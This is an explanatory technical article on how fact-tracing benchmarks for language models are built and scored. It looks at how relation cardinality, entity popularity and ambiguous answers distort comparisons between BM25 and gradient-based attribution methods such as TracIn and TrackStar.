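# How relation cardinality, entity popularity and ambiguous answers distort fact-tracing benchmarks

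## How a fact-tracing benchmark is built and scored

Fact tracing is the task of finding which of a language model's training documents taught it a particular fact. A language model learns by predicting missing or upcoming words in a very large body of text, and after enough training it can complete "Paris is the capital of" with "France". Nothing in the model records which document that came from. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) proposed fact tracing as a task and built the first quantitative benchmark for it. Part of the motive was that models also assert false things, and a person who can find the documents behind an assertion can check them.

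Fact tracing is a branch of training data attribution, which tries to link a model's outputs to individual training examples. Researchers use benchmarks to compare the many methods proposed for this. A fact-tracing benchmark needs a set of facts and, for each fact, a list of the documents that count as correct. Nobody can label millions of documents by hand, so the builders take facts from a knowledge base (a database that stores facts in a fixed format) and use rules to match them to text. A method's score therefore depends partly on those rules.

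### One fact from start to finish

The benchmark of Akyürek and colleagues includes a fact about the British composer Kenneth Leighton, stored in a knowledge base as a triple of subject, relation and object: (Kenneth Leighton, instrument, piano). A sentence template for the relation turns the triple into the query "Kenneth Leighton plays ___", with the answer "piano". The documents that count as correct are the query's labelled proponents. A proponent is a training example that made the model more likely to give an answer. One of the labelled proponents for this query is a Wikipedia sentence about a prize-winning fantasia that Leighton wrote for piano.

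A method under test receives the query and a pool of candidate documents, scores each candidate, and sorts the pool from highest to lowest score. Any candidate that is not a labelled proponent is a distractor. Akyürek and colleagues print the top three results of three methods for this query. BM25, a word-matching formula from search engines, ranked the fantasia sentence first. A method that compares the model's internal representations ranked it third, behind sentences about the artist Clare Leighton and the silent-film actress Lillian Leighton. TracIn, which compares gradients, had no labelled proponent in its top three. Its results were about someone educated at Leighton Park School, the Episcopal priest Kenneth Bray, and the Leighton Road Evangelical Church.

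BM25 therefore does better on this example. But according to the fantasia sentence, Leighton *wrote* for the piano, which a strict reader might not accept as evidence that he played it. The label comes from semi-automatic annotation, which Akyürek and colleagues warn can contain errors.

### FTRACE-TREX, step by step

The benchmark, FTRACE-TREX, combines two older resources. T-REx (Elsahar et al., 2018) is a corpus of Wikipedia abstracts (the opening paragraphs of articles) annotated with the triples each sentence expresses and the positions of their subjects and objects. LAMA (Petroni et al., 2019) is a set of fill-in-the-blank test sentences generated from templates. Its facts use the same triples as T-REx, so the two can be matched.

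The training examples come from T-REx. For each fact in a sentence, Akyürek and colleagues hid either the subject or the object and trained the model to fill the gap. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023), which reused the benchmark to test its own method, gives the example of "Paris is the capital of France", which becomes "___ is the capital of France" with "Paris" as the target. The procedure produces 1,560,453 masked examples covering 552,381 distinct facts and 488 relations.

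The benchmark takes its 31,479 queries from LAMA, one per fact, covering 41 relations. A T-REx example counts as a labelled proponent of a query if its sentence is annotated with exactly the same triple. These annotations mostly miss indirect support. For example, Akyürek and colleagues note that a model could learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that gives his birthplace as Honolulu. A query has 83 labelled proponents on average, counting different maskings of the same sentence separately.

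Some sentences express several facts. If a sentence states two facts and the masking hides a word belonging to the first, the text that supports the second remains visible, so it is unclear whether the example should count for both. The benchmark avoids this problem by scoring whole sentences, giving each sentence the highest score among its maskings.

Akyürek and colleagues also had to choose queries whose facts the model had learned from these examples and not earlier. They used mT5-base, a multilingual model with 580 million parameters, whose pretraining text had included all of Wikipedia. When a model already predicts an answer confidently, its gradient on that answer shrinks towards zero, which leaves gradient methods with little signal. This problem is known as saturation. They therefore fine-tuned mT5 on the T-REx examples and kept the queries for which the right answer was missing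 from the model's top three guesses before fine-tuning and ranked first afterwards. Before fine-tuning, the model had the right answer in its top three for 24.3% of the queries, and its accuracy afterwards was 47.42%. The cut-off is a little arbitrary, as they acknowledge, because the model may already have partly learned an answer that missed the top three.

Scoring all 1.5 million examples for every query was too expensive, since gradients for one query's shortlist alone took about 15 minutes of computation. Each query instead has a candidate set with four parts:

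- all its labelled proponents;
- the 100 examples that BM25 ranks highest;
- 100 random examples with the same answer as the query;
- 100 random examples from the whole collection.

The second group contains distractors that share many words with the query. The third is included because Akyürek and colleagues had noticed that attribution methods tend to retrieve examples that have the same answer as the query, regardless of their subject.

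A shortlist makes the task easier for gradient methods but not for BM25. Removing distractors can only move a labelled proponent up the ranking, so a method's score on the shortlist is an upper bound on its score over the full collection. BM25 gains nothing, because its 100 highest-ranked distractors are all on the list. Gradient methods do gain, because the shortlist leaves out most of the examples they would have ranked above the labelled proponents. So if BM25 beats a gradient method on the shortlist, it also beats it on the full collection, but a gradient method that does well on the shortlist may do worse on the full collection.

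### The TrackStar evaluation set

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, dropped the shortlist. To trace facts through pretraining, where models acquire most of their knowledge, they trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters from scratch on English C4, a filtered collection of web text with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. They called their attribution method TrackStar.

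Their facts also come from T-REx. They started with 2.3 million facts from a processed version that lists alternative names for each entity, and joined these to the original 11.1 million facts to recover entity identifiers and source sentences, keeping only unambiguous matches. They then removed every fact with more than one correct object, such as the countries that border France, and nine relation types that they judged ambiguous or noisy, including "part of" and "instance of". This left 1.2 million triples over 97 relations. For each relation they wrote a template by hand that a left-to-right model can complete, so that (Carleton College, country, USA) becomes "Carleton College is located in the following country:". The evaluation uses 5,415 of these facts, sampled to balance rare and common facts and to cap frequent answers. Across the full set, the 8-billion-parameter model gives the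 right answer 32.4% of the time.

Chang and colleagues ran the queries against two pools. One is the full set of 19.6 million T-REx sentences, where a fact has 2.5 labelled proponents on average. A sentence is labelled a proponent if it comes from an abstract that T-REx marks as stating the fact and contains the annotated subject, object and relation. Because many mentions in T-REx lack annotations, a sentence from such an abstract also qualifies if some form of both the subject's and object's names appears in it. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this second rule biases the labels slightly towards word matching, but they kept it because too many true statements went unlabelled without it. The bias favours BM25, but nobody has measured by how much.

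The other pool is all 365 million passages of C4, which has the advantage of being the models' training data but has no fact annotations. Chang and colleagues labeled the passages with an entailment model, a language model fine-tuned to classify whether one text supports another. The model scores how well each sliding window of three sentences supports the queried fact, and a passage counts as supporting the fact if its best window scores at least 0.50. In a blinded hand check, they found a false positive rate of 13% and a false negative rate of 11%. Slightly over half of the errors were fuzzy cases, in which a passage implied the fact without strictly stating it.

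The same sentence could therefore be labelled a proponent in one design and a distractor in another. The entailment model may accept a web passage that strongly implies a fact, while in FTRACE-TREX the passage would need to be annotated with the identical triple.

### Ranking by words and ranking by gradients

BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the query, and the language model plays no part in it. In the version that Akyürek and colleagues used, the score of a document $z$ for a query $q$ is

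$$\text{BM25}(z,q)=\sum_{t\in q}\log\frac{N+1}{N_t}\left(\frac{(k_1+1)\,f(z,t)}{k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{L(z)}{L_{\text{avg}}}\right)+f(z,t)}+1\right)$$

The sum runs over the words $t$ of the query, including its answer. $N$ is the number of documents, $N_t$ is the number that contain $t$, $f(z,t)$ is the number of times $t$ occurs in document $z$, and $L(z)$ is the document's length, which the formula compares with the average length. The constants $k_1$ and $b$ are adjustable.

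The logarithm gives rare words more weight. In a collection the size of FTRACE-TREX, a surname that occurs in 15 examples would have a weight of about 11.6, and a word that occurs in 150,000 examples a weight of about 2.3. The fraction grows with each repetition of a word but levels off, and it is smaller in long documents. The final "+1" adds the same amount to every document's score for a given query, so it doesn't change the ranking. A sentence that contains "Kenneth", "Leighton" and "piano" will therefore outrank nearly everything else for the Leighton query, which is much of the reason BM25 is hard to beat on this task.

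Gradient-based attribution starts from the model. The loss $L$ measures how badly the model predicts a text, and the gradient $\nabla L$ lists, parameter by parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Training on a document $z$ moves the parameters a small step $\eta$ against the document's gradient. To a first approximation this lowers the query's loss by $\eta\,\nabla L(q)\cdot\nabla L(z)$. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a step on the document also helps with the query. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds up these products over several saved states of the model from different points in training, called checkpoints. Some documents have very large gradients and would come near the top for every query, so Akyürek and colleagues divided each gradient by its length, which turns the product into a cosine:

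$$\text{TracIn}(z,q)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\nabla L(q,\theta_k)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_k)}{\lVert\nabla L(q,\theta_k)\rVert\;\lVert\nabla L(z,\theta_k)\rVert}$$

Here $\theta_k$ stands for the model's parameters at checkpoint $k$; Akyürek and colleagues used three checkpoints.

TrackStar computes the same cosine, but it corrects the gradients first and uses only the final checkpoint. Chang and colleagues divide each component of the gradient by its typical size during training, so that a few erratic parameters cannot dominate. They then compress the result by random projection to 65,536 numbers, because the index for C4 would otherwise be unmanageable. Even at that size, it takes up 87 terabytes. Finally, they multiply by a matrix that reduces the weight of directions common to all the queries. Those directions mostly reflect the template. Without this correction, a query about the country of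 Carleton College tends to retrieve text that resembles "is located in the following country" and has nothing to do with the college.

These corrections raise the score substantially. On the T-REx sentences, a plain gradient product scored 0.064 on the measure defined next. Dividing by length, with no other correction, raised that to 0.266, and the full method reached 0.365. A result for "gradient methods" is therefore a result for the particular version tested.

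### Mean reciprocal rank and the headline results

The usual score is the mean reciprocal rank, or MRR. For each query one finds the position of the first labelled proponent in the ranked list, takes 1 divided by that position, and averages over the set of queries $Q$:

$$\text{MRR}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_q}$$

For the Leighton query, BM25 scores 1, the representation method 1/3, and TracIn at most 1/4. Akyürek and colleagues also give the query "Mishal Husain works for ___", with the answer "BBC". All three methods rank the same labelled sentence first, so each scores 1. TracIn's next two results are about other people named Husain and have nothing to do with the BBC, but this doesn't lower its score because MRR depends only on the rank of the first hit. Over these two queries, BM25 averages 1.0, the representation method 0.67, and TracIn at most 0.63. Both research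 groups also report a measure called Recall@10, but they define it differently.

On FTRACE-TREX in 2022, BM25 reached an MRR of 77.55 on a scale of 100. TracIn reached 62.38 with checkpoints from pretraining and 48.56 with checkpoints from fine-tuning, averaged over three random draws of 200 queries. A baseline that favoured examples with the right answer reached 14.50, so TracIn was doing more than matching answers. Akyürek and colleagues searched for the best layers and gradient scaling for TracIn but ran BM25 on default settings.

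TracIn ranked the documents better with the checkpoints from pretraining, even though the model had learned to answer these queries correctly during fine-tuning. Akyürek and colleagues call this surprising and suggest saturation and similar sentences in the pretraining data as possible causes.

Park and colleagues repeated the test with a smaller mT5 model of 300 million parameters. BM25 scored 0.77, their own gradient-based method, TRAK, scored 0.42, and TracIn scored 0.09. They caution that these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones because they used a different model.

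On the 19.6 million T-REx sentences, Chang and colleagues measured 0.592 for BM25 and 0.365 for TrackStar. Gecko, a general-purpose text-embedding model that also has no access to the language model under study, got 0.620, so word-counting methods are not the only ones that beat TrackStar. BM25 stayed well ahead of TrackStar when the templates were reworded in two other ways. TrackStar led on a separate test of how much a further training step on the retrieved text raises the model's probability of the answer. Chang and colleagues also showed that the shortlist had hidden how poorly TRAK performs on the full collection, where it scored 0.001, compared with 0.401 when they reproduced the small candidate sets.

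A later rerun of the FTRACE data with newer models gave the same order. *DATE-LM* (2025) reports results for 285 facts, each with ten supporting examples in a training set of 6,708.

| Test | Candidates | BM25 | Gradient methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues, mT5-base | labelled proponents plus up to 300 distractors | 0.776 | TracIn 0.624 (pretraining), 0.486 (fine-tuning) |
| Park and colleagues, mT5-small | same design | 0.77 | TRAK 0.42, TracIn 0.09 |
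| Chang and colleagues, 8B model | 19.6 million T-REx sentences | 0.592 | TrackStar 0.365 |
| Chang and colleagues, 8B model | 365 million C4 passages | 0.687 | TrackStar 0.338 |
| *DATE-LM*, Pythia 1B | 6,708 examples | 0.680 | gradient similarity 0.350 |
| *DATE-LM*, Llama 3.2 1B | 6,708 examples | 0.797 | gradient similarity 0.265 |

BM25 has the highest score in every row, but comparing scores between rows is less reliable. BM25 does not depend on the language model, yet its score rises from 0.680 to 0.797 between the last two rows, and reaches 0.850 in a further run with Llama 3.1 8B. Something about the test must have changed, perhaps how the text was split into words or which examples were selected.

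### Confounds

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, point out that published results conflict. BM25 beats gradient methods on the benchmarks of Akyürek and of Chang but trails them on the tests that *DATE-LM* introduced. In the *DATE-LM* rerun of the FTRACE data, however, BM25 is far ahead, so its ranking depends on the test set even within one publication. Yu and colleagues argue that nobody can tell from the published scores which difference is responsible, because the benchmarks differ in training text, query construction and task all at once.

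A confound here is a property of the benchmark that changes scores and that a reader can mistake for a difference between methods. Suppose one method does better on subjects with rare names and another does better on subjects with common names. Which method has the higher average score will then depend on the mix of names in the benchmark, and readers can't tell this from the averages alone.

Three confounds come from the knowledge-base triples. Relation cardinality is the number of objects a subject can have under a relation, and the number of subjects an object can have. For example, a person has one birthplace, France has several neighbours, and many people share a native language. Entity popularity is how often the training text mentions a person, place or thing, and it varies widely. For facts in the TrackStar data, the number of C4 passages that mention both the subject and the object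 ranges from zero to roughly a million. Ambiguous answers include answers that are correct for many different queries and names that fit more than one entity. The 31,479 queries of FTRACE-TREX have only 2,266 distinct objects. The triple that Chang and colleagues used places Victoria Park in Australia, but there is also a Victoria Park in London.

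## Relation cardinality: how many answers a query has and which documents support it

Researchers sort relations into three types by cardinality. In a one-to-one relation, each subject has one object and each object has one subject. France has one capital, Paris, and Paris is the capital of no other country. In a many-to-one relation, each subject has one object, but many subjects share it. Most people have one native language, which they share with many others. In a many-to-many relation, a subject can have several objects and an object can have several subjects. A person can have several occupations, and many people can have the same occupation.

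The number of right answers to a query also depends on whether it hides the subject or the object of the triple. "X is a citizen of ___" has one answer for most people, while "___ is a citizen of France" has tens of millions. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) hid only objects when they introduced LAMA in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, but they note that a benchmark can still ask for subjects if it includes reverse relations, such as "contained by" alongside "contains". Akyürek and colleagues describe hiding either the subject or the object of a LAMA sentence to make a query, although the queries they print all hide the object.

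Some training examples in FTRACE-TREX hide the subject and others hide the object. This matters less than the citizenship example suggests, because a real sentence usually contains other clues. With Kenneth Leighton's name hidden, the sentence about his fantasia still gives his dates and the title of the piece, which fit only one person. But the hidden words still determine what the model learns to predict. BM25's top three results for the query "Kenneth Leighton plays ___" are all this one sentence, with "composer", "Kenneth Leighton" and "piano" hidden in turn. All three are labeled with the piano fact, even though the first trains the model to predict his occupation.

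### Three rules for what counts as support

A benchmark could use at least three rules to label which documents support a query. Under the identical-triple rule, a document counts only if it states the queried subject, relation and object. Under the any-true-object rule, a document also counts if it gives another correct object for the same subject and relation. Under the same-answer rule, every training example with the same answer text counts, whatever it is about. The table applies these rules to three queries.

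| Query and answer | Identical triple | Any true object | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of ___ (France) | documents stating that Paris is the capital of France | the same documents | every example with the answer "France", such as one about where Lyon is |
| The native language of Mammootty, an Indian film actor, is ___ (Malayalam) | documents stating that his native language is Malayalam | the same documents, unless he has a second native language | every example with the answer "Malayalam", including those about other speakers |
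| Ricky Gervais works as ___ (comedian) | documents stating that he is a comedian | also documents stating that he is an actor, a writer or a director | every example with the answer "comedian", whoever it describes |

FTRACE-TREX follows the identical-triple rule, so a sentence that only calls Gervais an actor would be a distractor for the query about him. Choosing between this rule and the any-true-object rule makes a large difference for occupations but none for capitals. *Prompting as Probing* (2022) reports averages of 7.42 professions per person and 5.6 neighbours per state in a dataset that lists every correct object. The average for place of death is 0.50, because many of the people are still alive and the correct answer for them is an empty list. Queries with an empty answer can't occur in FTRACE-TREX or the TrackStar set, because both start from existing triples.

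One TrackStar query is "Michel Sardou works as:", and its answer is "actor". Sardou is better known as a singer, and TrackStar's top retrieved passage is about the stage lighting on his 2012 concert tour. The passage gives no evidence that he acts, so the identical-triple rule makes it a distractor. But a reader who wanted to know where the model learned Sardou's occupation might well accept it.

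The any-true-object rule requires a full list of objects for every subject. *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (2023) comes close to providing one for LAMA's 41 relations. Its dataset has up to 100,000 subject-relation pairs per relation, each with all the objects listed in Wikidata, the public knowledge base behind T-REx. But Wikidata's lists have gaps. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) left relations such as "made from material" out of *BEAR*, a test of factual knowledge in language models, because Wikidata often names only a few of an item's materials.

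The choice of rule can reverse the order of the methods. Akyürek and colleagues also report MRR under looser criteria, which seem to credit a retrieved example for matching only one part of the triple. In one column, TracIn with fine-tuning checkpoints scores 99.53 and BM25 scores 88.25, but under the identical-triple rule they score 48.56 and 77.55. The column is headed "Subject" but probably counts shared objects, because the baseline that selects examples only by their answer scores 98.14 in it. If so, this version of TracIn is nearly perfect at finding examples with the right answer but much worse at finding the ones that also have the right subject. With pretraining checkpoints, TracIn scores 86.49 in this column, slightly below BM25, so the reversal also depends on the checkpoints.

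### LAMA's relations by cardinality

Petroni and colleagues divided LAMA's 41 T-REx relations by cardinality and reported how often several models ranked the right answer first. BERT-large, a 340-million-parameter model that fills in hidden words, did best. Their baseline always guessed the relation's most common answer.

| Group | Relations | Facts | Baseline | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
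| One-to-one | 2 | 937 | 1.78% | 74.5% |
| Many-to-one | 23 | 20,006 | 23.85% | 34.2% |
| Many-to-many | 16 | 13,096 | 21.95% | 24.3% |
| All | 41 | 34,039 | 22.03% | 32.3% |

These results are from 2019 and the models are long out of date, but the grouping still matters because FTRACE-TREX takes its queries from LAMA. (Akyürek and colleagues count 31,479 facts in the 41 relations, somewhat fewer than Petroni and colleagues.) BERT-large beat the baseline, which gives the same answer to every query, by about 73 percentage points on one-to-one relations, 10 on many-to-one relations and only 2 on many-to-many relations.

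There is only weak evidence that facts get harder to learn as cardinality rises. The one-to-one group has just two relations and under 3% of the facts. One of the two relations is "capital of", and capitals are unusually well known. The ranking of the groups also changes with the system. A relation extractor, which reads sentences that state the facts and had help identifying the entities, scored 10.0% on one-to-one relations and 36.7% on many-to-many relations. Three of the weaker language models also did better on many-to-many than on many-to-one relations.

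Queries with several right answers are also hard to score. LAMA gives "Uganda" as the answer to "Kenya maintains diplomatic relations with ___". BERT-large's five most probable completions were India, Uganda, Tanzania, China and Pakistan, and Kenya has diplomatic relations with all five. To allow for this, Petroni and colleagues removed any other object that their data listed as valid before ranking, but true answers missing from the data still counted as errors. Wiland and colleagues, however, describe LAMA as marking other true answers wrong. In their example, "Germany shares a border with ___", LAMA's answer is Poland and Denmark is an error. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile fully, though the second may reflect how later researchers used LAMA.

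Researchers do not agree on the grouping either. A table by Wiland and colleagues puts none of LAMA's relations in the one-to-one group, 7 in the many-to-one group and 34 in the many-to-many group, although their text gives "has capital" as an example of a one-to-one relation in LAMA. The grouping depends largely on whether a few exceptions, such as a country with two capitals, are enough to move a whole relation to another group. It may be better to count answers for each query. Kalo and Fichtel (2022) did this in *KAMEL* and found that only 1,035 of LAMA's 31,479 queries, about 3%, have more than one listed answer. Petroni and colleagues had put 38% of the facts in many-to-many relations. Most subjects in those relations therefore have a single listed object, either because they have only one or because the data is incomplete.

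### Later measurements

BEAR removes several of these problems. It has 7,731 facts in 60 relations. Each fact has exactly one correct answer, and within a relation every answer is correct equally often, so guessing the most common one gains nothing. BEAR puts each possible answer into a complete sentence and counts the sentence to which the model assigns the highest probability as the model's choice. Across 22 models, the large gap between one-to-one and many-to-one relations disappears. Llama-2-13b, the best model, scored 66.5% on one-to-one relations and 67.0% on many-to-one relations. BERT-large, which had scored 74.5% and 34.2% on LAMA, scored 16.6% and 20.3% on BEAR.

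In BEAR, one-to-one relations offer up to 60 possible answers and the others at most 25, so random guessing gets 1.7% in the first group and 5.1% in the second. Equal scores may therefore mean that models know the one-to-one facts slightly better. But the 40-point gap on LAMA probably came from which facts were in each group and how common their answers were. BEAR has no many-to-many relations, so it can't show whether those are harder.

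KAMEL includes queries with more than one correct answer. Of its 46,800 test queries over 234 relations, 4,296 have between two and ten. The model must list every correct answer, and its score is F1, which combines precision (the share of its answers that are right) with recall (the share of the right answers that it gives). Kalo and Fichtel use the languages of the actress Natalie Portman as an example. The correct list has five languages. A model that answers "English; Spanish; French; Italian" gets three right, for a precision of 75% (three of four) and a recall of 60% (three of five).

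The best model, OPT-13b, had an average F1 of 17.62%. Queries with one answer scored close to this average, queries with two answers scored somewhat above 5%, and queries with more than two scored between 1% and 5%. Part of this drop comes from the prompt. Kalo and Fichtel put ten solved examples before each query, and most of these had only one answer, which biased the model toward giving just one.

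Scores on individual KAMEL relations also don't follow cardinality. "Native language" scored 62.75%, while "capital of" scored only about 15%, though it belongs to the group that looked easiest on LAMA. "Shares border with" scored zero, but Kalo and Fichtel attribute this to its subjects, which are mostly small municipalities. KAMEL samples its subjects at random from Wikipedia, and many are obscure, so these scores mix the effects of the number of answers and the obscurity of the subject.

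Probes like these test whether a model can produce an answer, which is different from finding the documents that support it. Singhania, Razniewski and Weikum (2023) note in *Extracting Multi-valued Relations from Language Models* that even methods for extracting facts usually assume one object per subject and relation. When they asked for all objects, the best method kept every candidate above a probability threshold learned for each relation, and it reached an F1 of 49.5%.

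### The facts that the TrackStar set leaves out

To deal with multiple answers, Chang and colleagues removed the facts that had them, along with nine relation types. Two concern class membership ("instance of" and "subclass of"), two concern parts and wholes ("has part" and "part of"), and three give the topic of a work or page ("main subject", "facet of" and "is a list of"). The other two give a person's residence and the administrative area in which a place lies.

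Most of these relations cause obvious problems. A village is in a municipality, a county and a state at once. People move house, which is why Wiland and colleagues excluded "residence" from BEAR. They also excluded "country", because its subjects range from ships to websites and no single template suits them all. Chang and colleagues kept "country" and use it in their example about Carleton College.

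If every subject has one object, the identical-triple rule and the any-true-object rule select the same documents, so the filter removes the need to choose between them. But it also limits the results to facts with a single listed object. BM25's lead over TrackStar on the T-REx sentences therefore gives no direct evidence about borders, band members or people with several listed occupations. It also doesn't cover class membership and part-whole relations, which LAMA, and therefore FTRACE-TREX, includes.

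The filter may also change which subjects remain in a relation. Knowledge bases tend to have longer entries for famous people, so a well-known performer is more likely than an obscure one to have three listed occupations and be removed by the filter. Chang and colleagues don't report how many facts this step removed from each relation, so the size of the effect is unknown.

FTRACE-TREX has no such filter, but its query selection has a similar effect. Akyürek and colleagues kept a query only if the fine-tuned model ranked its answer first. Suppose LAMA contains both (Germany, shares border with, Poland) and (Germany, shares border with, Denmark). Both facts produce the same prompt, and the model ranks only one country first, so at most one of the two queries is kept. Facts about subjects with many objects are therefore rarer among the kept queries than in LAMA as a whole.

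### True answers that the benchmark marks wrong

Removing facts with several listed objects still leaves facts that have several true objects but only one listed. For example, the query "Ricky Gervais works as:", with the answer "comedian", survived the filter, presumably because the data listed only one of his occupations. The 8-billion-parameter model answered "actor", and the benchmark marked this wrong, although Gervais is both.

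Chang and colleagues found this case while studying the 1,592 evaluation queries that the model got wrong. For each wrong answer, they used TrackStar to retrieve ten passages from C4 and the entailment model to check whether any supported it. For 28.5% of the queries, or about 450, at least one did. When they read these cases, they found that many of the "wrong" answers were also true. The top passage for Gervais calls him an "actor, director and writer" and also calls him a comedian, so it supports both the model's answer and the benchmark's.

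The 28.5% is not an estimate of how often the model was right after all. It includes queries with an ambiguous name, such as Victoria Park, and some that make no sense, such as "City is located in the following country:", for which the benchmark's answer is Finland. The entailment model also accepts some passages it should reject. But the figure may also leave out true answers, because Chang and colleagues looked at only ten passages per query and TrackStar may have missed supporting passages.

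A second count comes from the set of wrong predictions that they released for other researchers. They started with 1,593 and removed by hand those where the query was clearly ambiguous or the model had not answered in the expected form. That left 966, so they discarded 39% of the supposed errors. They do not say how many they removed for each reason.

The labels have a limited effect on the attribution scores, because Chang and colleagues retrieved documents for the benchmark's answer whether or not the model had given it. They do affect the comparison between facts the model gets right and facts it gets wrong. TrackStar's MRR was 0.358 on the first group and 0.379 on the second, and BM25's was 0.591 and 0.593. These small differences are hard to interpret because the second group includes facts about people like Gervais, for whom the model gave a true answer.

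### What cardinality should do to attribution scores

Neither Akyürek and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues report attribution scores by cardinality. Chang and colleagues split their results by how often a fact occurs in the training text, by template and by whether the model answers correctly. Akyürek and colleagues split theirs by whether the model learned the fact in pretraining or fine-tuning. We can still work out how cardinality should affect the scores from the way the methods calculate them.

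Suppose a query has $k$ correct one-word answers, and the model has learned them all and gives each a probability of $1/k$. Compare the query with a training example that has the same prompt, and consider only the model's last step, where it turns its internal representation into probabilities. At that step, the gradient for an answer $o$ is proportional to $p-e_o$. Here $p$ is the list of probabilities for all words, and $e_o$ is a list with a 1 for the answer and 0 for every other word. If the training example has a different correct answer $o'$, the product of the two gradients is proportional to

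$$(p-e_o)\cdot(p-e_{o'})=\sum_i p_i^2-p_o-p_{o'}=\frac{1}{k}-\frac{2}{k}=-\frac{1}{k}$$

If the training example has the same answer as the query, the product is

$$(p-e_o)\cdot(p-e_o)=\sum_i p_i^2-2p_o+1=1-\frac{1}{k}$$

The first result is negative because, if "comedian" and "actor" each have a probability of one half, training on "actor" takes probability away from "comedian". A gradient method should therefore score that example as harmful to the query. Dividing by the gradients' lengths gives a similarity of $-1/(k-1)$ for $k$ answers, which is −1 for two answers and about −0.17 for seven, a number close to the average number of professions given above.

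BM25, by contrast, should rank a sentence that calls Gervais an actor just below the sentences that contain both his name and "comedian", and sometimes above them if it is shorter. The sentence lacks only the word "comedian", and his name has a high weight because it is rare. So under the identical-triple rule, documents with other true answers are difficult distractors for BM25 and easy ones for a gradient method. Moving a benchmark to the any-true-object rule could not lower any method's MRR, because it only adds labelled documents. BM25 should gain more than a gradient method, since it already ranks the added documents near the top.

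The value $1-1/k$ is also the squared length of the query's gradient at this step. With one correct answer, it is zero once the model puts all its probability on that answer. With two answers it is 0.5, and with seven about 0.86, however well the model has learned them, because it has to split its probability among them. Saturation should therefore be worst for queries with a single answer.

If this is right, removing facts with several answers helps BM25 by removing distractors that would have lowered its score and by keeping the queries on which gradient methods have the weakest signal. But the calculation leaves out the model's earlier layers, which could have the opposite effect. A passage about Gervais's acting may strengthen the model's representation of him as an entertainer and so make "comedian" more probable too. Real models also rarely spread probability evenly over the correct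 answers.

Researchers could test this with existing data by scoring LAMA's 1,035 queries with several listed answers separately from the rest. They would have to match the two groups on subject popularity, because KAMEL's results show that researchers can easily mistake an effect of obscurity for an effect of cardinality.

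## How the number of supporting documents changes the metrics

A famous fact appears in more documents than an obscure one, so a benchmark that labels every supporting document gives the famous fact more labelled proponents. Akyürek and colleagues found that, in FTRACE-TREX, facts mT5 had learned in pretraining had on average 2.5 times as many labelled proponents as facts it learned only in fine-tuning. They had expected a difference, because models tend to learn frequently mentioned facts first, and they warned that the difference makes scores on the two groups hard to compare.

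The difference between benchmarks is much larger. A query in FTRACE-TREX has 83 labelled proponents on average, while a fact in the TrackStar set has 2.5 labelled sentences, although both sets of labels come from T-REx. Part of the gap arises because FTRACE-TREX counts maskings. Each labelled sentence has at least two, one for the subject and one for the object, so the 83 proponents come from at most about 41 sentences. Akyürek and colleagues also report matching roughly 448,000 sentences to their 31,479 queries, which makes the average at least 14 sentences per query. The rest of the gap probably comes from the choice of facts and from a stricter labelling rule in the TrackStar set. Chang and colleagues don't accept a pronoun as a mention of an entity, so a sentence that refers to its subject only as "she" gets no label.

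### The score of a random ranking

The number of proponents affects the score even if a method sorts the candidates at random. Suppose there are $N$ candidates, of which $P$ are labelled proponents. The proponents divide the ranked list into $P+1$ gaps: one before the first proponent, one after the last, and one between each neighbouring pair. Each of the $N-P$ distractors is equally likely to fall into any gap, so on average $(N-P)/(P+1)$ of them come before the first proponent. The expected rank of the first proponent is therefore

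$$\mathbb{E}[\text{rank}]=1+\frac{N-P}{P+1}=\frac{N+1}{P+1}$$

The expected reciprocal rank is higher than 1 divided by this number, because a lucky draw with a proponent in first place raises the average a lot and an unlucky draw can't lower it by much. It has an exact formula too:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\text{rank}}\right]=\frac{P}{N-P+1}\left(H_N-H_{P-1}\right),\qquad H_n=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n$$

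with $H_0=0$. The table gives both values for several mixes of proponents and distractors.

| Labelled proponents | Distractors | Expected rank of the first | Expected MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 300 | 4.6 | 0.42 |
| 41 | 300 | 8.1 | 0.29 |
| 14 | 300 | 21 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 300 | 76 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 19.6 million | 4.9 million | 0.000002 |

On a shortlist like the one in FTRACE-TREX, a random ranking would score about 0.42 for a query with 83 proponents and about 0.05 for a query with three. The last row is close to the TrackStar test on the T-REx sentences, where a random ranking would score almost zero.

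Extra proponents also raise the scores of methods that are better than random, even when the pool is large. Suppose a method has a 20% chance of ranking any given proponent above all the distractors, independently of the others. With one proponent, the method puts a correct document first 20% of the time. This rises to 49% with three proponents and 89% with ten, even though the method is no better at identifying supporting documents. Real proponents are not independent, since many are near-copies of each other, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

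### An average of 83 is not a typical query

The figure of 0.42 almost certainly doesn't apply to FTRACE-TREX as a whole, because proponent counts are usually very uneven, with a few famous facts having far more than the rest. Suppose nine queries have three proponents each and a tenth has 803. The average is 83, but with 300 distractors per query a random ranking would have an MRR of about 0.13. A random MRR of 0.42 across the whole benchmark would be worryingly close to the 0.486 that TracIn scored with fine-tuning checkpoints.

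Published results are consistent with this. Random-Target, Akyürek and colleagues' answer-matching baseline, ties all examples that have the query's answer for first place. Every labelled sentence should be in that group, because one of its maskings hides the answer. The baseline should therefore do better than a random ranking of the whole shortlist, but its MRR was still only 0.145. If it breaks ties at random, that is about the expected score for four or five labelled sentences among 100 distractors with the same answer. Ranking the same number of labelled sentences randomly among 300 distractors would give an MRR between 0.06 and 0.07.

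This estimate is rough. The baseline's score comes from queries that the model learned in fine-tuning, and these have fewer proponents than the others. The benchmark also scores whole sentences, so there are fewer proponents and fewer distractors than the counts of maskings suggest. Still, luck probably explains much less of the FTRACE-TREX scores than the average of 83 suggests.

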